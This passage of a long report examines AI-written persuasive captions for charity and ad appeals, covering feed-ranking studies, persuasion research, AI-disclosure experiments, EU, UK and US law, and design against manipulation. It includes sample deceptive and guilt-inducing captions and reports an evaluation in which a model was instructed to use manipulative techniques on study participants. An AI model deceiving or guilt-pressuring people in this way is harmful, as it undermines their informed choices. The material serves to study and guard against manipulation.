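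It also does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. In PsyPost's *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, Miskolczi says that even crude pictures drew strong reactions if the story was compelling. This suggests that the words matter a good deal, but testing that would require showing the same pictures with different captions.

About 8 per cent of the comments were attempts to start a conversation, such as wishing everyone a good evening. Miskolczi thinks some of these commenters were talking to bots. If so, lonely people may have lost something even if the posts never changed their minds.

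### What the feed rewards

How many people see a caption depends heavily on how a platform ranks posts. Many platforms prioritise posts they predict a user will engage with, for example by liking or replying. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested which posts this kind of ranking favours on Twitter, now X.

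In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

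| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17), although they also felt slightly happier (+0.12). People wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that ranking kept people on the site longer.

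People can engage with a post because they dislike it. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that X was more likely to show people posts that conflicted with their stated values than posts that matched them. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More*, one of the researchers explains that the software learns from angry replies and shows people more of what provoked them. A reader who answers caption D with "How dare you?" could therefore help it reach more people.

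Asking people what they want to see might help, but it could also mean they see less from political opponents. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The reordered feed was less angry, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. With more tweets to choose from, the software might have found some polite ones from opponents.

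Northwestern's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a more promising redesign, tested on the social network Bluesky. Engagement ranking again favoured moralised, emotional and toxic political posts, but a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users reduced this effect. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* reports that people also enjoyed the platform more with this feed.

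The Twitter audit excluded advertisements, so its findings apply to a charity's ordinary posts but not to its paid appeals. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. That experiment couldn't show whether ranking changes what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, charities that test captions in the feed will tend to learn to write angry ones.

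### Is the danger overstated?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks fears of mass persuasion go too far. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can change minds in experiments but argues that getting people's attention is harder, a problem researchers avoid by paying participants. Simon also cites a study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single messages, a category that includes captions.

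Competition weakens persuasion further. Simon points out in an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that people already discount messages from politicians and news outlets they distrust, and will probably do the same with AI. Voters also have loyalties that formed long before they saw any particular advertisement.

Field experiments support much of this. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite an experiment in which 1.7 million American voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months. The effects on turnout were very small, though not zero. They also cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people chose in general elections. Commercial advertising does slightly better. On average, spending 10 per cent more on it raised sales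 by about 1.2 per cent in the short term.

The 2026 American midterm elections were a test of AI content in political campaigns. In October, Ridout and Franz (2026) reported that year's campaign spending in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the final total at $187 million or more. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending but lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7 per cent replied.

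Tadepalli infers that AI persuasion had little effect. The low reply rate is good evidence that attention is scarce, but the election result is much weaker evidence for this inference. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The result makes a huge effect unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a small one.

Small effects could still matter if enough people see a message. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If a caption persuades one extra person in every thousand, showing it to ten million people would persuade 10,000. On this view, AI has only a limited role, because a better caption may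 matter less than a larger audience. But AI could also help a sender reach more people by writing captions that they share or argue about.

Popular messages aren't necessarily persuasive. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) found that online video advertisements were about 10 per cent less persuasive for every additional million views they had received. The larger audience more than made up for this loss until an advertisement reached three to four million views, after which total persuasion fell.

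Small effects might also accumulate. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week, so a new message could arrive before the effect of the last one had worn off. But they calculate that measuring the combined effect of several messages would take an unrealistic number of participants. The experiment with 754 advertisements suggests that effects accumulate only modestly, at least in an American presidential campaign where voters also heard from the other side.

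The sceptics are probably right about elections, where persuasion has to overcome old loyalties and opposing campaigns. Their case is weaker for donations and purchases, which people can make within seconds. Even a caption that persuades hardly anyone can make many readers feel guilty, and this harm grows with the size of the audience.

### Who gains and who is most exposed

The clearest gains go to organisations that couldn't previously afford good writing. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade (2026)* predicts that AI will help people and groups with few resources most, because it makes content easier to produce. In the experiments by Caffier and colleagues, AI appeals raised slightly more money than those by amateurs, so a charity run by volunteers probably has more to gain than one with professional fundraisers. Such a charity may not need the most expensive model. Bocconi describes a study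 of 24 models that wrote short political messages, which concluded that making models bigger would not by itself make them much more persuasive.

Testing still favours large charities. A small charity with 2,000 followers can't show each caption to 30,000 people unless it pays for advertising. A shared model like AdLlama could help, because it has already learned from other advertisers' tests, but the charity would then depend on a platform that measures success by clicks. The platform also gains from extra clicks, whichever advertiser gets them.

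Health agencies have a better case for using emotional captions than charities that compete for the same donations. If a caption persuades someone to get vaccinated, no other agency loses a patient, so the benefits needn't cancel out. Simon mentions research in which chatbots reduced people's concerns about the HPV vaccine. Captions will probably do less. Simon and Altay note that campaigns urging smokers to quit have little effect compared with raising cigarette prices. An agency that saves money on writing might do more good by spending it on longer clinic hours.

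Cheap writing also helps content farms and fraudsters, and there is less evidence about whom they harm most. The pictures in Miskolczi's study often showed elderly people, but the study classified comments rather than commenters, so it can't show whether older users were easier to fool. *Persuasion Pipeline*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, warns that generative AI lets companies continuously refine their advertising to young people. The concern is reasonable, but a description of what companies can do doesn't show how much it affects teenagers. People who respond to guilt may be at greater risk than any age group, because each click or donation gives senders a reason to send them more appeals to guilt.

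Simon's larger fear is that careless use of AI will erode trust in institutions, even if it persuades hardly anyone. Charities could lose trust in the same way, since readers who have seen enough invented birthdays and lonely grandmothers might doubt a real photograph of a woman in a flooded doorway. None of the studies above measured this loss of trust. If it happens, well-known charities could rely on their reputations, but a small local charity that had just learned to write good appeals would find it harder to prove that its flood was real.

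## Do labels and laws protect the audience?

If fake birthday posts make people doubt real photographs, an honest charity might try to keep their trust by saying how it made its appeal. Many lawmakers favour this kind of disclosure, usually through a label on content that AI made or helped to make. Experiments show that disclosure can change what readers do. But it mostly makes them wary of AI and does little to help them recognise manipulation.

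### How donors react when they learn about the AI

In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested fundraising letters written by people, by AI, and by one and then edited by the other. Every version increased donations by a similar amount when readers didn't know where the letter came from. The increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI had played a part, even if AI had only edited a person's letter. A charity that discloses that a model tidied up caption B ("The water took her children's beds. £10 buys dry bedding.") might therefore lose as many donations as one that discloses that a model wrote every word.

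Mansouri, Niessen-Ruenzi and Sepehri (2026), in *AI-Generated Fundraising Campaigns*, found a similar pattern on the fundraising website GoFundMe. Among more than 117,000 campaigns, those with text more like AI writing raised more money. That alone doesn't show that AI helped, since polished writers may also have richer friends. But AI-written campaigns also raised more than human-written ones in an online experiment. When the use of AI was disclosed, donors gave less to the AI-written campaigns than to the human-written ones.

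*When Transparency Is Costly* (Xu, 2024) suggests that disclosing AI authorship reduces donations by reducing empathy. In an experiment, 601 people read an appeal for medical costs written by either a person or AI, and only some knew which. The AI's appeals aroused about as much empathy as the human ones, and readers who felt more empathy gave more. Readers who knew that AI had written the story felt less empathy and gave less. But the patient is just as ill whoever writes the appeal, and the loss of donations could fall hardest on people who used AI because they were too sick to write or because they write badly.

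*To believe or not to believe?* also reports a 601-person experiment on AI authorship and disclosure in crowdfunding, but it measures donors' trust. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The largest loss comes from Kickstarter, where people help fund creative projects. In August 2023, the site began requiring creators to explain how they used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared projects that used AI with projects that didn't, before and after the change. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8 per cent and the number of backers by 23.9 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the average amount given per backer also fell by roughly a fifth.

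Disclosure may have caused only part of the drop. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching for keywords, both before and after the rule. Creators who mentioned AI before the rule had chosen to, and may have been proud of it, while later creators had no choice, so the keywords may have found different kinds of projects. The effect may also be smaller for charity appeals, because Kickstarter's backers are paying for someone's creative work and may feel that they are getting less of it, while people who give to flood relief aren't paying for the caption.

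### Suspicion of AI and suspicion of manipulation

Donors may also see the use of AI as a sign that someone is trying to manipulate them. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) describes four studies of this. People who learned that AI had designed a charity's appeal were less willing to donate than people who learned that a person had designed it, and suspicion of manipulative intent explained the difference. The effect shrank when the charity explained that AI saved money on promotion and administration, but how much it shrank depended on the charity's size.

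This suspicion is a poor guide to manipulation. A human fundraiser could have written caption D ("Would you leave her there?") without AI. A reader who distrusts B because AI wrote it and trusts D because a person did is probably wrong about both. The explanation about saving money may be true, but it has the same weakness, because it would reassure readers about caption D as much as about caption B.

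The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) describes work by Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee on why people accept AI in some advertisements and mock it in others. The researchers think people accept AI when the campaign needs it. Coca-Cola, for example, let fans make thousands of their own pictures with its logo. People object when AI looks like a shortcut, and they can feel tricked when advertisers use it to arouse emotion, as with a generated picture of a hurt or hungry child.

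Magee's explanation is that people remember that machines don't feel, and notice that the caption seems to be written as if this one does. That objection is stronger against a caption that expresses grief than against one that reports a loss, as caption B does, because the beds are gone whoever wrote the sentence. Magee also expects people to get used to AI, as they did to computer-generated effects in films, so the penalties in these studies may shrink.

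The wording of a disclosure also matters. On Kickstarter, detailed and sincere-sounding disclosures reduced the loss, while very positive ones made it worse. In follow-up experiments, Wang and Liang found that too much enthusiasm made people suspect the creator of deceptive claims about AI, and then doubt their competence. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that advertisements were more credible when they stated clearly what AI had done. A charity would probably do better with "AI suggested five wordings and our staff checked the facts" than with "Made with AI", although the first disclosure is longer than caption B.

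Disclosure could push charities towards more emotional writing. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research in which third-person stories worked better for human fundraisers and first-person stories for AI. The difference came from how much concern readers felt, not from how credible or competent they thought the fundraiser was. A charity that has to disclose its use of AI might therefore change caption B to "The water took my children's beds", as though the woman were speaking. If she never said it, the disclosure requirement would have led to a less honest caption.

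### Messages that persuade despite a label

Labels have much less effect on political arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

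The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points, but even then the message would have kept about four-fifths of its effect. Nearly everyone who saw the label believed it, so people hadn't simply ignored it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it. Older people, however, responded about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one.

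Calling the AI an "expert" may have made it sound more trustworthy than a plain label would. The messages were also unusually likely to stay persuasive when labeled, because Gallegos and colleagues had asked for arguments based on evidence, corrected the factual errors, and picked policies on which few people had firm views. They expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding messages more.

That would explain much of the difference from the donation studies. People can weigh evidence about drug prices without caring who collected it, but a story about suffering works partly because they imagine someone behind it. The results may also differ because survey respondents give up nothing when they change an answer, whereas donors give up money and may welcome a reason to keep it.

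Results for ordinary advertising are mixed. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes experiments with pictures in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19 per cent more clicks than those by human experts. Telling people that AI was used cut the click-through rate by 31.5 per cent. If both figures applied to the same advertisement, the labelled AI version would get about 18 per cent fewer clicks than the human one.

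EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*, by contrast, reports that the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads with 900 Americans and found no significant decline in brand choice, liking or memory. With a few hundred people or fewer for each label, the study could have missed a modest effect. Viewers may also pay little attention to small text in a video, and a label can't reduce sales or protect viewers if they don't notice it.

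### Who wrote it and how it works

If one model wrote all four flood captions and the charity labelled each of them "Written by AI", the same label would appear under the plain description in caption A and the lie in caption C ("She will not survive another night without you"). Readers would not learn from it whether the woman was in danger, or that caption D had drawn the most clicks in a test. If a fundraiser had written caption D and software had only selected it, it might carry no label.

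A more useful notice would explain how the caption is trying to influence readers, for example "We chose this question because it got the most clicks" or "You are seeing this because you gave after a similar appeal". None of the studies above tested a notice like this. It might not stop readers from feeling guilty, but they would at least know what to be wary of.

Labels also put honest charities at a disadvantage, because donors punish them more for admitting that they use AI than for using it. A charity would gain nothing by leaving out the label if readers assumed that every unlabelled appeal came from AI. But among the people in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues who saw no label, only 31 per cent thought AI had written the message, while 39 per cent thought a person had.

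A charity in this position can label its captions and lose money, stop using AI, or say nothing. Saying nothing is easy, because a ten-word caption gives a reader or a detector very little evidence of whether AI wrote it. A compulsory label would put honest charities on equal terms with the rest only if someone could catch those that ignored it. Until then, common labels might even help liars, because a fraudster who writes caption C by hand needs no label and might look more sincere than an honest charity that has one.

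### What EU law requires people to disclose

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, creates four duties. Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are interacting with one, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. They must also label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

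Hardly any of this applies to a caption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include image captions and alt-text (picture descriptions for people who can't see the picture) among the short outputs that need no machine-readable mark. The Commission probably had plain descriptions in mind, but caption C is also an image caption. A long advertising text, such as the 1,000 characters that AdLlama could work with, seems less likely to count as short.

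A charity that publishes an AI-written caption has no duty to tell readers that they are interacting with AI, because the model can't reply and so they aren't interacting with it directly. A chatbot on the charity's website would have to identify itself, and so would a bot that answered comments under the post.

The rule on public-interest text may not cover a flood appeal, because it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Staff review is a sensible protection against mistakes such as a wrong price, but it doesn't protect the audience from caption D, which the staff chose deliberately.

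The Act defines deepfakes as pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a caption can't be one. A generated photograph of a flood victim is less clear. The woman resembles nobody in particular, but the picture could still count if it seemed to show a real village under water. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the Commission's example of an advertisement with a real product in front of a generated background, which isn't a deepfake as long as it doesn't mislead people about the product.

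The duty on emotion recognition could require the charity to inform the woman in the doorway but not the reader. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. A system that inferred from someone's searches that they were grieving, and chose that evening to show them caption D, would therefore fall outside the definition. But a caption writer that inferred relief from the woman's face might fall inside it. Noting that she is smiling wouldn't count, because the Act separates obvious expressions from the emotions behind them.

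People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything. Platforms that only host a post don't have to label it either, though the Commission encourages them to keep existing labels. A company that hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so it doesn't have to comply.

The guidelines also exempt systems that researchers develop and use only for science, and give the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human. A secret experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might therefore not have to identify its bots, though it would still have to meet the ethical standards for research. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

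Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August get longer to add machine-readable marks, but the amendment did not postpone the other transparency duties. The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

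### The EU's bans on manipulation

Transparency alone doesn't make a caption lawful, because the Act has also banned some uses of AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and deception among them, along with harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. Breaking these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

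The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if a practice meets every part of the definition. The captions in the table are assumed to be written by a model. The verdicts are inferences because no court has ruled on anything like the flood example.

| What the ban requires | Caption C | Caption D |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, deceptive | Arguable |
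| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably | Doubtful |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Some do | Some do |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Rarely | Rarely |

Caption C meets the first four parts fairly easily. Readers who believe a woman will die tonight can't make an informed decision about her, and some will give money they would otherwise have kept. Caption D is harder to judge because it contains no false statement and a reader has time to think before answering.

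A charity probably could not fully defend caption D by arguing that nobody "purposefully" designed it to manipulate and that the system only learned what got clicks. The ban covers the effect of a practice as well as its objective, and in its 2025 guidelines on the bans the Commission accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. A model like AdLlama is therefore not exempt just because Meta trained it only to get clicks. However, the Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, provided they comply with other laws.

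The last requirement, significant harm, matters most for captions. The preamble describes it as harm with a sufficiently important adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, significance depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. A donor who gives £10 because of caption C has been deceived and has lost £10, but for most people that isn't significant harm.

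The result changes with the circumstances. If a fraudster used caption C to talk a pensioner out of £5,000, the financial harm would probably be enough. If a system learned that someone with depression always responds to guilt, and showed them appeals like caption D every night for months, the psychological harm might be enough too, since the preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. Proving that harm would be difficult, because the appeals might come from 30 different charities and each could say its own caption did almost nothing.

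A harm can also be large in total but small for each person. If 1,000 people each give £10 because of caption C, they have lost £10,000 between them. The ban refers to harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add the losses together. A court might not agree, particularly if the money did buy bedding.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no deceptive or manipulative technique. A campaign that aimed caption D at older people because their age made them easier to pressure could be exploiting such a vulnerability. A campaign aimed at people prone to guilt would not be, because that is a matter of temperament. Grief is at best an uncertain case. The ban also requires significant harm, so even the campaign aimed at older people would normally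 be lawful if each of them gave £10.

The harm requirement has a reasonable purpose, since without it regulators could threaten fines of millions of euros over a sentimental biscuit advertisement. But it also means that the best-known law against AI manipulation rarely applies to ordinary captions and leaves small wrongs to other laws.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is much easier to violate. A company violates it by misleading the average consumer in a way likely to affect a purchasing decision. Nobody has to show significant harm or the use of AI.

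Suppose a bedding company advertised duvets with the flood photograph and promised to give £1 from each sale to the woman's family. Caption C would be a misleading practice, because people might buy a duvet to save a life that isn't in danger. Caption D might be misleading too, because it suggests that the woman depends on the reader, and the directive covers advertisements whose overall presentation deceives people even if every word is accurate. The company could answer that nobody takes the caption's question literally.

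The rules against pressure are less likely to help. They cover harassment, coercion and undue influence, and undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer. A stranger advertising in a feed has no such power. But the directive does ban traders, in all circumstances, from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The bedding company therefore can't ask people to buy a duvet to save its staff's jobs, even if the danger is real. There is no equivalent ban on asking them to buy one to save the woman in the picture.

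Most charity appeals fall outside these rules, because the directive covers traders selling to consumers. A charity that sells Christmas cards can count as a trader, but one that only asks for donations usually doesn't. National charity and fraud laws may still apply to caption C.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which has applied to unfair practices since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under the Act, consumers' circumstances can also make them vulnerable, and these could include a recent death in the family.

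British charities must also follow the advertising industry's code, which covers appeals for donations. Advertisements must not mislead, or cause fear or distress without a good reason. Caption C would break the first rule. Caption D might break neither, since guilt is not quite distress and flood relief is a good reason. The Advertising Standards Authority can tell a charity to withdraw an advertisement but can't impose a fine.

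### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law, as Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article. Three parts of the proposal matter for captions.

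Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A similar ban already exists, but only for online platforms. The new ban would apply even without significant harm, and would be the closest thing in EU law to a general rule against manipulating customers online. But it covers only interfaces, including features such as a hidden cancel button. A court might decide that the words of an advertisement in someone else's feed are content and not part of an interface.

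The current directive's test for vulnerability refers to infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5 would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This would cover a bereaved person far more clearly than the AI Act does, but it would still not cover someone who simply feels guilty easily.

Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling to target advertisements at people if the trader is reasonably certain that they are children or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. The blog points out that Article 12 does not include this. A company could therefore still use clicks to identify adults who give in to guilt and send them its version of caption D, as long as it uses no sensitive data.

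The Commission could investigate companies itself in the most serious cross-border cases and fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the ideas but question the proposal's scope, coherence and ability to protect people effectively. The proposed rules concern businesses and consumers, so an ordinary appeal for donations would probably fall outside them.

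### American law

The United States has no general federal law on AI manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, meaning advertising with a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. The bedding company's caption C would easily meet this definition. For caption D, the FTC would look at the overall impression the advertisement gives, much as an EU court would.

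The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Its 1980 policy statement on unfairness differs from the AI Act on small harms, because a small loss to many people can count as substantial. A practice that costs 1,000 people $10 each might be enough. But emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a guilt trip that makes a million people slightly miserable but costs them no money is hard to challenge under either the FTC's rules or the AI Act.

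The FTC has little power over genuine charities, so much of the work falls to the states. In March 2026, Pennsylvania's Attorney General and other state attorneys general wrote to GoFundMe about donation pages it had created without the charities' consent. They complained that pages showed wrong names, logos and charitable purposes, and they raised possible violations of state laws on charitable solicitation and consumer protection. They also demanded that GoFundMe disclose everything that affects a person's decision to donate (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026: *Attorney General Sunday, Colleagues Demand GoFundMe Prove Removal of Plagiarized Web Pages*). A state could use the same kinds of law against caption C, whether or not AI wrote it.

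Free speech law limits how much further the states can go. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina could not force professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money had reached charities. In 2003 it held that states may prosecute fundraisers for fraud, so punishing caption C raises few constitutional problems. A rule that every charity must label AI-written appeals might conflict with the 1988 decision, especially as the label seems to cost charities money. Banning caption D for making people feel guilty would be even harder to defend.

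New York has gone furthest in regulating artificial people. A law signed in December 2025 and effective from June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer", a computer-generated figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law doesn't cover captions, and it applies only to commercial advertisements for goods and services. The bedding company would therefore have to disclose a generated flood victim, but a charity that only wanted donations probably wouldn't.

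### What remains lawful

Caption C is risky for a company almost anywhere, mostly because of existing laws against fraud and misleading claims. A charity can probably publish caption D without a label in all of these places without breaking the law, as long as someone on its staff has read it first.

There are good reasons not to ban it. A judge would have to decide how guilty readers ought to feel about a flood, and a rule strict enough to prohibit caption D could discourage charities from using caption B. Most people can also scroll past a single question without lasting harm.

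These reasons are weaker when a system has chosen both the caption and the reader. EU platforms must already let people see the main reasons they were shown an advertisement, but this doesn't cover how the sender arrived at the words. No rule described here requires a charity to reveal that a caption got the most clicks in a test, or that the model that wrote it learned from people who clicked to stop feeling guilty. A regulator reading captions one at a time would not see this either, because the evidence is in the records of what the system rewarded and whom it targeted.

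## How can a caption system be designed and tested against manipulation?

The companies that build caption systems hold records that regulators rarely see, and they decide what the systems are optimized for. They can prevent some manipulation before anyone reads a caption, but they first have to define manipulation.

### Turning a definition into a design

Klenk recommends a method called design for values, which has three stages. Designers choose a definition of what they want to protect, ask the people affected for their views, and turn the definition into requirements for the system. They repeat these stages until the requirements are specific enough to build from.

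Different definitions of manipulation lead to different caption systems. The table shows this with the flood captions: A (the plain description), B ("The water took her children's beds. £10 buys dry bedding."), C ("She will not survive another night without you.") and D ("Would you leave her there?").

| If manipulation is... | The system should... | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| hidden influence | tell readers how it chose the caption | D can appear, with a note about the click test |
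| influence that bypasses deliberation, for example through emotion | filter out emotional wording | Only A is left |
| trickery | check claims and feelings against the facts | C fails, and so does D if the check covers what a caption implies |
| pressure | limit how often it asks | D can appear once but not every day |
| indifference to readers' reasons | reject captions that give no good reason, then test the rest for clicks | C and D never reach the test |

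A cautious designer might combine all five definitions, but Klenk warns that a very broad definition burdens a system with too many requirements. In this example, it would leave the charity with caption A. A remedy for one kind of manipulation, such as a note about the click test, may do nothing about another.

Asking readers has limits too. Klenk points out that people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation, and that their views on how serious it is vary with the context. Their opinions also can't settle what counts as manipulation, because a system might persuade people that its own methods were fair. Designers also need to keep monitoring a system after release, because a system that learns from its users can get worse over time.

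The same choice affects how researchers test for manipulation. *CogManip* (2026) defines it as strategic, covert influence and divides it into 15 strategies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises a hidden objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. A test for hidden objectives alone would probably pass caption D.

### Looking for manipulative techniques

AI companies have mostly tried to prevent harmful outcomes, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) recommends also examining the process of persuasion. Outcomes are hard to predict, because advice to count calories can help one person and harm another who is underweight. Whatever the outcome, a manipulative technique interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves, and designers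 can look for it before release.

El-Sayed and colleagues group persuasive techniques into six mechanisms and rank them by how likely they are to do this kind of harm. They call the ranking inexact and invite others to dispute it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Risk | Mechanism | Example in a flood appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Caption C's false claim |
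| Higher | Manipulative strategies, such as stirring up fear or guilt | Caption D |
| Intermediate | Seeming human | A model writes, "I cried when I saw this picture" |
| Intermediate | Building trust and rapport | "We can tell how kind you are" |
| Intermediate | Changing how a choice looks | A donation form already set to £50 |
| Lower | Personalisation | Telling past donors what their last gift bought |

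Their approach covers text that an AI writes for a person to publish, so it applies to captions. They cite research by Antonetti and colleagues in which guilt appeals persuaded people for longer when they combined words and pictures than when they used words alone. Caption B carries some risk too, because it leaves out that the woman is staying with a neighbour, and El-Sayed and colleagues list selective use of facts as one way to change how a choice looks.

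The easiest way for a company to apply this list is to tell the model to avoid the techniques on it, but such instructions can fail unpredictably. The company can also train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to recognise the techniques, and then block the captions it flags or penalise them in training. In one earlier study, as few as 80 labelled examples were enough for a good safety classifier, and Jigsaw, a Google company, has built classifiers for fearmongering and scapegoating. But the people who label the examples may not notice manipulation, and may even prefer texts that flatter them.

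Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used part of the list to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About two-thirds discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, while the rest read cards that favoured one side. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative techniques and another to argue for a given goal without deceiving anyone.

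An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model told not to deceive people. That instruction did not stop the second model from pressing people in other ways. Yet the model told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy or getting them to sign a petition or donate.

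Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. They may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. The analysis was exploratory, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. But they suggest that a company can't measure manipulation by how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour.

Results in one setting were also a poor predictor of results in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and people in India usually responded differently from people in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues did not study pictures or material that AI writes for others to publish, so a caption system would need its own tests.

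### A penalty for false claims

The simplest change to a click-trained system is to make lying expensive. Suppose captions B, C and D have click scores of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, and the charity subtracts a penalty, λ, for every claim that its records don't support:

score = click score − λ × number of unsupported claims

Caption C contains one unsupported claim, so its score is 1.6 − λ. Any λ above 0.6 puts it below caption B. But caption D contains nothing false, so its score stays at 1.8 however large λ is.

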